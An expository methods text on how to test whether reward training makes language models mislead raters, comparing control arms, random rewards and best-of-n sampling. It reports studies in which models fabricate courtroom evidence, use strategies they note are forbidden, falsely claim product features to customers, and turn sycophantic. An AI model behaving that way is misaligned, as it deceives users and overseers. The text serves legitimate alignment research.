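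The experimenter could reveal that problem by reporting how far each model's answers have drifted from the starting model's, which the KL term in the RLHF objective measures. The experimenter could also save several checkpoints from each arm and compare those that had drifted equally far. These checkpoints would differ in their number of updates, so it would be best to report comparisons both at equal drift and at equal numbers of updates.

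For the disputed reading task, the prompts would be Wen and colleagues' 8,525 training questions. Another model could write an argument for each of the two choices, and the continued model could be trained to reproduce one of them, picked at random. Raters would then judge its answers alongside those of the supervised-only and RLHF models. If its wrong answers were as convincing as the RLHF model's, training in writing arguments would be enough to explain the result without a reward.

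## Training on a ground-truth reward and on uninformative rewards

Continued supervised training gives the control model more text but no reward. To isolate the effect of the reward, an experimenter can keep the starting checkpoint, prompts, optimizer and number of updates the same and change only which answers are rewarded. One arm trains on rater approval or a proxy for it, and another trains on correctness. Further arms can use rewards unrelated to either, such as rewards assigned by coin toss.

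### The comparison of changes

Let $m_S$ be the false positive rate of the shared starting model, $m_A$ the rate after training on approval, and $m_T$ the rate after training on correctness. The effect of rewarding approval instead of truth is the difference between the two changes:

$$(m_A - m_S) - (m_T - m_S) = m_A - m_T$$

Three made-up results show why the starting model still needs to be rated, even though the starting rate cancels.

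| Start | Approval-trained | Truth-trained | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 40% | Rewarding approval made wrong answers more convincing |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | Rewarding truth made wrong answers less convincing |
| 40% | 70% | 50% | Both kinds of training added 10 points, and rewarding approval added 20 more |

The trained models differ by 20 points in every row. But in the middle row, training on approval did not make the model more misleading, and a reader who saw only the gap would conclude that it had.

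Subtracting the correctness arm's result from the approval arm's removes only the effects the two arms share, and they may not share much even after the same number of updates. PPO learns from differences in reward between answers. If every answer to a hard question is wrong, a reward for correctness gives them all zero and the model learns very little, while a reward model still ranks them by how good they sound. The approval arm may therefore drift further from the starting model over the same number of updates.

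The arms will also make different mistakes, so a fair comparison again uses only questions that every arm gets wrong. But here both arms start from the same rate, so the one that rises more in percentage points also rises more in odds.

### Wen and colleagues' correctness arm

Wen and colleagues ran a smaller experiment of this kind, repeating the training with a perfect reward in place of the imperfect one. In the reading task, the model earned reward only for choosing the right answer, and in the programming task only for passing every test. Raters then judged its outputs on a random 160 of the original 250 questions, enough to show a large effect but not to measure it precisely.

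Correctness rose under the ground-truth reward, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. Wen and colleagues conclude that flaws in the training reward led their main models to exploit human weaknesses. They also take the gain in correctness as a sign that their RLHF code worked.

The gain shows that the optimizer could learn from a good reward. It doesn't show whether the inputs were intact, because the optimizer could work correctly even with the code that cut off the stories.

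Still, this arm bears on the dispute with Chandna and colleagues, though neither side makes much of it. It probably used the same input code as the main experiment. If so, its language model was also missing most of each story, and missing text alone can't produce the large rise in misleading outputs, because the rise was much smaller here. The difference was the reward, which in this arm was based on the answer key and didn't need the story. That fits the view that a reward that can't check answers causes the large rise, but it leaves open whether ordinary developers would use such a reward.

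The programming half makes the cleaner comparison. Both rewards come from running the whole program, and they differ only in whether it must pass the two easiest tests or all of them. When the model was trained on all the tests, raters became more confident and better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The comparison still doesn't isolate the accuracy of the reward, because fewer programs pass every test than pass the two easiest. The model trained on all the tests therefore had fewer successes to learn from and may simply have changed less.

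### The unrewarded argument

In the reading task, the two rewards differ in what they score as well as in accuracy. The reward models scored the choice and the argument together, while the correctness reward ignored the argument. Under the correctness reward, a model could earn full reward for the right letter followed by a poor explanation, so training did not encourage good arguments.

Wen and colleagues found that the model rewarded for truth gave generally unconvincing explanations, and raters often answered "unsure". Because "unsure" counted as a rejection, the low false positive rate may mean only that the model never learned to write persuasively about anything, not that the reward made it more honest.

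Two features of the reward changed at once, and separating them takes four arms.

| | Reward depends on the argument | Reward ignores the argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers required** | Matched arm (not run) | Wen and colleagues' correctness arm |
| **Right answers not required** | Approval-trained arm | Random reward (not run) |

The matched arm would score the argument just as the approval arm does, but only when the choice is right:

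$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} V(x,y) & \text{if the choice is right} \\ V_0 & \text{if the choice is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $V(x,y)$ is the reward model's score and $V_0$ is a constant below every score it gives. If $m_M$ is the false positive rate of this arm, the gap that Wen and colleagues observed splits in two:

$$m_A - m_T = (m_A - m_M) + (m_M - m_T)$$

The difference $m_A - m_M$ is the effect of rewarding wrong answers that are convincing, and $m_M - m_T$ is the effect of rewarding convincing arguments even when only right answers qualify for the reward.

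Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a reward of this form in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school math problems, and a smaller one, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct. A prompt told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Under what they call the correctness-gated convincingness reward, a helpful solution received the verifier's score if it was correct and a fixed penalty of −2 if it was not. A sneaky solution received the score only if it was wrong.

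Training worked less well with this reward than with the alternative the researchers preferred. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning anything about correctness. Because training went poorly, they never showed the solutions to people. An experiment on misleading outputs would have no sneaky role, so this problem should not arise.

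The matched arm is also limited because it can still reward a language model for inventing quotations. In the earlier example, a reward model without the story scores plain arguments 0.5 and arguments with invented quotations 0.7. Suppose $V_0$ is zero and the language model guesses, so it is right half the time. It can then expect $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ from a plain argument and $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$ from one with invented quotations. Inventing quotations still raises its expected reward, though by half as much as before, because it doesn't know which of its answers are right and so can't save the quotations for those.

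On the shortened stories, both the matched arm and the approval arm would probably become more misleading, so comparing them would be of little use. The comparison is informative only when the model has the full text and can to some extent distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

### Why a truth-trained model is not a neutral baseline

Training on correctness alone can make outputs harder to judge. Kirchner and colleagues lightly fine-tuned a GPT-4-family model on math, including human-written derivations, then used PPO to train it as a prover rewarded only for correctness. It became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still correct.

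Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a rater's help matters most.

The contractors' accuracy reflects two kinds of mistake, accepting wrong solutions and rejecting right ones. If raters accept what they can't follow, training on correctness raises $m_T$, and the comparison of changes will understate the harm of rewarding approval. If they reject what they can't follow, as seems to have happened in the reading task, $m_T$ falls and the comparison will overstate the harm. An experimenter should therefore also report the true positive rate for the truth-trained arm, since a model whose right answers are rejected along with its wrong ones is a poor standard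 of honesty.

Kirchner and colleagues' main method was meant to keep solutions readable. Over several rounds, they retrained the verifier on solutions from earlier provers, including sneaky ones, and then trained a new prover to satisfy it. By the end, contractors judged the helpful solutions about as well as they judged the starting model's, and the prover solved more problems than at the start. It still solved fewer than the prover trained on correctness alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

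They also tried rewarding the verifier's score alone, regardless of correctness, which is close to the approval arm in the dispute. They stopped each round once the prover's accuracy in training had fallen below 20%. Human judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between rounds, but this result came from a pilot study that the researchers describe as possibly flawed. The study has a correctness arm, a gated arm and a persuasion arm on the same task, and it would have come close to settling the matter for math if the same people had judged all three. The arms also stopped at different points, some after a fixed number of steps and others when a condition was met.

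A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), leaves the problem-solving model unchanged and trains a second model to translate its solution into a form that is easier to check. This preserved the system's accuracy and seemed to improve readability, though human evaluation is still to come.

The arrangement could also remove the need, in studies of misleading outputs, to restrict comparisons to questions that both models get wrong. If one fixed model picks the answers and two translators learn to present them, one trained on approval and the other on correctness-gated approval, then both arms have exactly the same wrong answers.

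### Scoring that rewards guessing

Rewarding correctness can also lead a model to confidently state more wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider graders that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A test-taker who believes an answer has probability $p$ of being right expects $p$ points from giving it and zero from abstaining, so abstaining never has a higher expected score, however small $p$ is.

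They found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade this way. Their argument is about what an ideal test-taker would do, and they did not train models to test it. But the correctness reward in Wen and colleagues' experiment has the same form, and training optimizes for expected reward.

Training on binary correctness can increase the number of misleading outputs without changing the false positive rate, which makes the increase easy to miss. For example, a model might answer 60 of 100 questions, getting 40 right and 20 wrong, and say that it doesn't know the other 40. If raters approve 40% of its wrong answers, it misleads them 8 times. Suppose training then teaches it to guess at the other 40 questions, and it gets 10 of them right, which brings its wrong answers to 50. At the same 40% rate, it now misleads raters 20 times, although its measured accuracy has risen from 40% to 50%.

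Wen and colleagues' model had to choose a letter in every arm, so this could not happen on their reading task. It would happen in the fairer version, where the model may reply that the excerpt doesn't settle the question. Kalai and colleagues suggest a remedy for evaluations that would also work as a training reward. A wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. Answering then beats abstaining when

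$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when } p > t.$$

A wrong answer loses one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%. (For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Adding such a penalty to a truth-trained arm would create an incentive to admit ignorance. Experimenters should count misleading outputs per question asked in every arm, as well as per wrong answer, because the rate per wrong answer alone will not show the increase from guessing.

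### Rewards that carry no information about quality

Training on a ground-truth reward replaces one informative reward with another. An experimenter can reward something irrelevant or superficial to find out how much of the change occurs even when the reward is uninformative.

| Reward | What earns it | What it would mean if misleading outputs rose as much as in the approval arm |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A coin toss, or the approval scores shuffled among answers | Reinforcement learning on these prompts is enough, whatever it rewards |
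| Format only | Ending with an answer in the requested form | Raters were responding to complete, tidy answers |
| Length only | More words, up to a limit | Longer answers explain the gain in approval |

In theory, a random reward should do almost nothing. If the reward $r$ doesn't depend on the answer $y$, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[r]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = 0,$$

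for the same reason that a model learns nothing on average from imitating its own answers. Only random drift should remain.

Training on random rewards has sometimes improved accuracy substantially. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics. Random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on the true answers, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments. Without the random-reward control, researchers would have credited all 29.1 points to the correctness reward.

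The gain did not carry over well to Llama and OLMo 2 models, which improved little or got worse. Even the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) similarly reports that random rewards, and rewards for answers known to be wrong, helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 but did little for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or harmed it. The version of the Qwen model that already had instruction training gained only marginally.

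Researchers still disagree about why random rewards change a model's behavior. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which PPO and related algorithms use to limit how much one update can change each token's probability, often to 20% in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so only decreases can be clipped. A token with a probability of 0.02 can reach either limit. Random rewards would then strengthen whatever the model already does most, which for this model meant reasoning in the style of computer code.

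Others blame contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Still others argue that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a signal, and that gains also appear in strong models outside the Qwen family. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are.

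Part of the apparent gain may also come from a low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* finds that the official chat format sharply reduced the Qwen base model's accuracy, and suggests that researchers had underestimated its ability before training. A model that only learns to handle the chat format will then seem to have learned mathematics. The weak supervised-only model in the disputed reading task had a similar handicap.

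*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a checkpoint of OLMo 2 with coin-toss rewards on prompts whose "questions" were strings of random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after 500 steps. The outcome was very different with the random tokens alone. The instruction was enough to elicit behavior the model already had, and some random updates happened to reinforce it.

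This seems to conflict with the finding that OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards, but the studies used different checkpoints and prompts. The 2026 study also found that one checkpoint changed more than another when both trained on identical answers and rewards.

A random-reward arm therefore measures what the optimizer does to a specific model on specific prompts, so it is not a placebo, and a result from another model can't replace it. If a prompt that asks for mathematics can bring out mathematics without useful feedback, a prompt that asks for an argument might bring out fluent argument in the same way. Wen and colleagues did not include a random-reward arm.

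To create an uninformative reward, an experimenter could score every answer with the real reward model and then shuffle the scores among the answers. Shuffling keeps the scores' average and spread, which a coin toss would change, but removes any link between an answer and its score. Suppose raters approved 40% of wrong answers at the start, 48% after training on shuffled scores and 65% after training on the real ones. Then 8 points of the 25-point rise under real scores would have nothing to do with what raters like. Random rewards push the model in no consistent direction, so the shuffled arm may stay close to the starting model. It therefore matters here too to compare the arms at equal drift from the starting model.

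*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) groups a reward for format alone with random and deliberately incorrect rewards, because none of them depends on sound reasoning. A format reward is also a useful control in studies of misleading outputs. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, part of the early gain came from the model learning to finish its answers, and a format-only arm would show how large that part was.

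In 2023, Singhal and colleagues studied a model trained against a reward model built from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. According to Wen and colleagues, the model exploited its reward by writing long responses of lower quality. Training a model on length alone tests whether length also accounts for misleading outputs. If the length-only arm becomes as misleading as the approval arm, then whatever else the reward model picked up about rhetoric or evidence did not make the outputs more misleading.

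Such a result would not rule out feedback as the cause, though, since feedback may make a model misleading partly by making its outputs longer. A length reward is uninformative about correctness but not necessarily about approval, whereas a shuffled reward is uninformative about both.

### Feedback before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, changed when the evaluator gives feedback. Their main setting is an online shop, where a chatbot advises a customer about three products. The chatbot can see a table of prices and features, but the customer can't. In one arm, the evaluator compares two conversations as soon as they end. In the other, which they call hindsight feedback, the evaluator first learns how the purchase turned out, such as whether the television had the 8K resolution the customer needed.

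As in Lang and colleagues' theory of partly informed raters, the evaluator without hindsight judges by a belief, which here the chatbot has just influenced:

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid \text{conversation})}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

Here $U$ is the customer's utility, $b$ is the customer's belief after the conversation, and $P$ comes from a separate model of the world that does not take the conversation as input. The chatbot can raise the immediate value by making the customer too optimistic. It can still influence which product the customer buys, but it can't raise a bad product's hindsight value by making the product sound good.

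Training used 10,000 preference pairs, with language models playing both the customer and the evaluator. True utility was zero if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase didn't meet the customer's requirement. If it did, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Under immediate feedback, simulated satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. Under hindsight feedback, both rose. In one example, the immediate-feedback model told the customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did, while the hindsight model said that none of the products had it.

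Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 people.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. Before then, their ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the hindsight model but not for the immediate-feedback model, so customers of the latter could not reliably tell whether it had served them well. Wen and colleagues' error rates show the same loss of ability to tell good outputs from bad.

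The experiment also avoids the main fault of the disputed reading task, because the chatbot had the whole product table and could always have answered honestly. The hindsight arm shows that training could teach it to do so.

The published comparison of people's experiences leaves out the starting model, so it can't show how much of the gap came from harm by immediate feedback and how much from the benefit of hindsight. Both happened in the simulation. Liang and colleagues did report the starting model's results on a separate set of benchmarks, and most of the gap on the hallucination test came from the benefit of hindsight. The starting model's average accuracy was 0.44, immediate feedback lowered it to 0.43, and hindsight raised it to 0.50. Comparing only the two trained models would have made immediate feedback look much more harmful on that test than it was.

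The human study also used only ten shopping scenarios, with answers written in advance. The very small *p*-values show that many people would react similarly to these answers, but ten scenarios are a small sample of what the chatbots would say. The feedback that trained both models was simulated. The study therefore shows that people can be misled by a chatbot trained to please a language model, but it doesn't show what the chatbot would have learned from their own feedback.

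### Rewarding persuasion, then penalizing deception

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded persuasion directly. They used 1,221 criminal trials from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small Qwen3 model argued for the prosecution over three turns from a fixed list of evidence, and a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played a juror. After each turn, the juror gave a probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

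Fabrication is measurable because any evidence not grounded in the fixed list counts as invented. Against a stubborn juror that began at 10% certainty, the prosecutor invented about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 steps. Over the same period, the 4-billion-parameter model's average effect on the juror rose from 49 to 86 percentage points, which took the juror to about 96% certainty. By the end of training, the prosecutor fabricated in nearly every game against the stubborn juror, but in 73% of games against a neutral juror that began at 50%.

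Wei and colleagues then tried to discourage this without changing the reward. They described the acceptable and unacceptable strategies in the prompt, which at first reduced unacceptable strategies per game by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. The improvement faded as training went on. The model sometimes noted in its written reasoning that a strategy was forbidden but used it in its argument anyway.

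Changing the reward worked better. With the same instructions in the prompt, the new reward subtracted 0.3 for each unacceptable strategy that an automatic auditor found, equal to the reward for moving the juror 30 points. After 200 steps, the number of unacceptable strategies per game had fallen by 57% in the 4-billion-parameter model and 55% in the 8-billion one. But persuasiveness, measured by the shift in the juror's belief, improved by only 27% and 26%, compared with about 76% and 132% in the original training, which used a different prompt. Starting from a model fine-tuned on clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini improved this trade-off.

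These reductions are measured in kinds of strategy, not individual fabricated claims, so a game with six fabricated claims and a game with one both score a single point for false information. Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, such as pressing the juror to change its mind. Distortion, which includes fabrication, was harder to train away.

Another arm tests whether the prosecutor fabricated because it couldn't tell real evidence from invented evidence. This was plausible because later checkpoints were worse than earlier ones at recognizing fabricated claims. Wei and colleagues kept the persuasion reward and added training in spotting fabrications until the model could do this almost perfectly. It still used about as many unacceptable strategies as before, so the ability to spot fabrications was not enough to change its behavior while the reward was the same for real and invented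 evidence.

This is good evidence that the content of a reward can drive fabrication, since the arms with and without penalties had the same kind of prompt, task and optimizer. But Wei and colleagues trained the penalized models for up to 200 steps and the others for 100. The problem also differs from the one Wen and colleagues studied. The prosecutor's job was to win, with no reward for reaching the right verdict, whereas rater approval is at least supposed to track whether an answer is right.

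One language model simulated the juror throughout, so the fabrication counts show only what persuaded that model. The same model also audited the strategies, both to set the penalties and to measure the results, so some of the reported improvement may come from arguments it missed as auditor. Checking the final arguments with an unrelated auditor would show how much, and testing them on human jurors would show whether the invented evidence persuades people.

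## Testing the reward model alone with best-of-n sampling

All the arms described so far involve training, and the random-reward experiments show that training can change a model's behavior even when the reward carries no information. Best-of-n sampling tests the reward model without training the language model. An experimenter draws $n$ answers to a question from the starting model, scores each one with the reward model, and shows raters only the highest-scoring answer. If raters approve more of the wrong answers after this selection, the increase comes from selection by the reward model, because nothing else has changed.

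Best-of-n also has an exact placebo, which PPO lacks. Picking among the $n$ answers by a random score is the same as drawing a single answer, so it has no effect beyond sampling noise. The experimenter can use the same pool of answers in every arm, picking by the reward model in one and by the answer key in another.

Keeping the weights fixed doesn't correct other flaws in the experiment, though. A reward model that isn't given the story still can't check quotations from it, and a starting model trained on debate arguments still writes like a debater. A rise in misleading answers under best-of-n shows that this reward model favors such answers from this starting model, but a better-informed reward model might not.

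### How far selection moves the answers

For an answer $y$, let $F(y)$ be the probability that a fresh answer from the starting model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of $n$ answers scores no higher than $y$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $F(y)^n$. Subtracting the cases in which all $n$ score lower gives the probability that the procedure returns $y$:

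$$\pi_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

This assumes that no two different answers have the same score. Researchers usually report the drift from the starting model as

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_0) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this expression is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs and the reward favors one of them. The true drift can never exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is nearly exact when every individual output is improbable and $n$ is not too large. That usually holds for answers of a paragraph or more, but not for answers that consist of a single letter.

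Suppose that 10% of a model's answers to a question are wrong but persuasive, and that the reward model scores them above all the others. Best-of-16 sampling returns one of them whenever at least one appears among the 16 draws, which happens with probability $1 - 0.9^{16} = 81\%$. Selection therefore makes these answers about eight times as common without changing the model. The KL divergence from the model's original distribution is at most $\log 16 - 15/16$, or about 1.8 nats.

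The result is very different when the starting model rarely produces the behavior.

| Answers drawn | Drift, at most (nats) | Behavior starts at 10% | Starts at 0.1% | Starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 34% | 0.4% | 0.0004% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 81% | 1.6% | 0.002% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 99.9% | 6.2% | 0.006% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | nearly 100% | 63% | 0.1% |

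Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any answer by at most $n$, so it can't find a trick that the starting model almost never tries. Reinforcement learning can find such a trick gradually, because each round of training samples from the updated model. A model that almost never cites an invented statistic might first learn that numbers earn more reward, then that precise numbers earn more still. By then, invented statistics may be common enough for the reward to reinforce them directly.

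### When selection makes a behavior more common

In the worked example, the behavior spread because the reward model scored it highest. Shapira and colleagues give the general condition, which is that a behavior becomes more common when it covaries with the reward among the starting model's own answers. The proof starts from the exponential reweighting given earlier for idealized RLHF, with its normalizing constant written out:

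$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]$$

Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The behavior's frequency is then $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z(\beta)$, and differentiating this ratio with respect to $\beta$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g\,r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(g, r).$$

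At $\beta = 0$, before any optimization, this is the covariance under the starting model. If a share $p$ of that model's answers show the behavior, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average reward between answers with the behavior and answers without it. Weak optimization therefore makes the behavior more common if answers that show it score higher on average. For a given difference in reward, the increase is fastest when half of the starting model's answers show the behavior.

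For stronger optimization, the exact change is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(\beta)},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over answers with and without the behavior. The same formula gives the false positive rate if it is applied to wrong answers alone. In the earlier example of approval training, a third of the wrong answers were persuasive, and training multiplied the weight of approved answers by four. So $m_1 = 4$, $m_0 = 1$ and $Z = 2$, the change is $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac23 \times 3 \div 2 = \tfrac13$, and the rate rises from 33% to 67%, as in the table there.

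An experimenter could test the reward model without any optimization by collecting several wrong answers to each question from the starting model, having people judge them, and checking whether the approved answers have higher reward scores. Scores should be compared only among answers to the same question, because a reward model may score all answers to one question higher than all answers to another.

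Best-of-n obeys a similar rule. If $U(y)$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than $y$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\, U^{\,n-1}\big).$$

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, whereas exponential reweighting also depends on how far apart the scores are. One method can therefore make a behavior more common while the other makes it less common. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which every answer with the behavior scores 1, while the other answers nearly always score 0 but occasionally score very high. For example, half of the answers might show the behavior, and 1% of the rest might score 10.

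| Optimization | Answers with the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Exponential reweighting, $\beta = 0.1$ | 52% |
| Exponential reweighting, $\beta = 1$ | 1% |
| Best-of-16 | 92% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 0.7% |

Best-of-16 usually returns an answer that scores 1, because its 16 samples rarely include one of the few answers that score 10. Strong reweighting gives those few answers so much weight that they make up nearly all of the resulting distribution.

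Counting how often labelers preferred the behavior also does not show whether the reward model scores it higher on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, winning 60% of comparisons corresponds to a score advantage of 0.41, and winning 1% corresponds to a disadvantage of 4.6. Suppose nine tenths of agreeable answers win 60% of the time against corrective ones, and the remaining tenth win 1%. Agreeable answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average reward is about 0.09 lower than that of corrective answers.

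### Reading the two methods together

An experimenter who runs both best-of-n and reinforcement learning against one reward model can get four results.

| Misleading answers rise under | What it suggests | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | The reward model favors misleading answers that the starting model already writes | The reward model is faulty or lacks information that developers would normally give it |
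| Reinforcement learning only | Training added something that selection could not | The behavior was too rare at the start, $n$ was too small, or the optimizer or extra training is at fault |
| Best-of-n only | The reward model favors misleading answers, but training did not teach them | Training was too weak, or it found another way to raise the reward |
| Neither | The reward model does not favor answers that mislead these raters | The study was too small, or both methods optimized too weakly |

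A rise in misleading answers under reinforcement learning but not under best-of-n sampling is the easiest result to misread, because the reward model may still be responsible. Training may have found misleading answers that would have scored just as well under best-of-n if the starting model had written them. The experimenter can check by scoring the trained model's answers with the same reward model. If its misleading answers score far above anything in the starting model's pool, the reward favors them, and best-of-n missed them only because they weren't in the pool. If they score no better than the starting model's ordinary answers, the reward probably isn't the reason for them.

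If best-of-n sampling and training both raise the approval rate for wrong answers, comparing the two increases indicates how much of the rise selection alone can produce. For example, if raters approve 40% of the starting model's wrong answers, 55% of the wrong answers that best-of-n selects and 65% of the trained model's wrong answers, selection alone can produce 15 points of the 25-point rise.

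Unlike reinforcement learning, best-of-n also uses the reward model during the test, so it can exploit scoring errors specific to a single test question. A trained model has to answer from what it learned on other questions. This difference may explain some cases in which only best-of-n shows an effect. To remove it without using PPO, an experimenter could fine-tune the starting model on the answers to training questions that the reward model scores highest, then test it on new questions, although this reintroduces weight updates.

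### Equal reward or equal drift

These comparisons are fair only if both methods optimized about equally hard. We would learn little about the reward model from comparing best-of-4 with a long PPO run. The evidence on how to match the two methods comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Using GPT-3 models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human labelers with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

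With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting model, the gold scores fitted two different curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on details such as the size of the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, and stronger selection beyond that point makes the answers worse by the gold standard. The researchers chose this curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed it with data up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

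PPO moved much further from the starting model in KL than best-of-n did for the same improvement. The KL of best-of-n grows only roughly as $\log n$, whereas each PPO step starts from the model the previous step produced. Some of PPO's KL increase is also unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL "should not be used" to compare how hard two methods have optimized. Matching on KL is still reasonable for two PPO runs, as with the random-reward arm, but here it would compare a heavily optimized best-of-n arm with a barely trained PPO model.

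Matching on proxy reward works better. The two methods looked much more alike on that scale, although PPO began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and later reached a higher peak gold score. An experimenter should therefore save PPO checkpoints throughout training and compare each with the value of $n$ that gives the same average proxy reward. If PPO reaches rewards that no feasible $n$ can match, best-of-n provides no comparison for outputs at those rewards.

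The experiment shows that selection alone is enough to exploit a reward model, but not that the selected answers would mislead people. The gold model stood in for the people whose preferences trained the proxy, so a falling gold score, the sign of overoptimization, means only that the simulated rater liked the answers less. The experiment did not separately measure correctness.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a similar design in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They report that one scaling law explains 97% to 99% of the variation, and that it holds for both best-of-n and "policy tilting", which reweights the model's answers. Tilting is not PPO, so this result doesn't overturn the earlier warning about comparing best-of-n and PPO by KL.

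### Tests on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested their condition on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to be accurate. They scored all 128 with three public reward models trained on human preferences. The accurate answers had the higher average score on most questions. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%, and this share was similar for all three reward models.

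The different instructions may have produced different styles as well as different positions. A reward model that rewards an encouraging tone would score the agreeing answers higher even if it did not reward agreement itself, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment.

They then applied best-of-n to a separate supervised model. As $n$ grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward model had favored agreement and fell on the others. This is partly true by construction, because they used the same reward model to sort the questions and select the answers. The experiment does add evidence that a preference measured on artificially prompted answers carries over to answers another model writes without such instructions.

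A PPO-trained version of the supervised model was also more sycophantic than the supervised model. This resembles the result in which sycophancy rises under both methods, but the PPO model was an existing public release, and Shapira and colleagues don't say that it was trained with the same reward model. A proper comparison would need the same reward model for best-of-n sampling and PPO.

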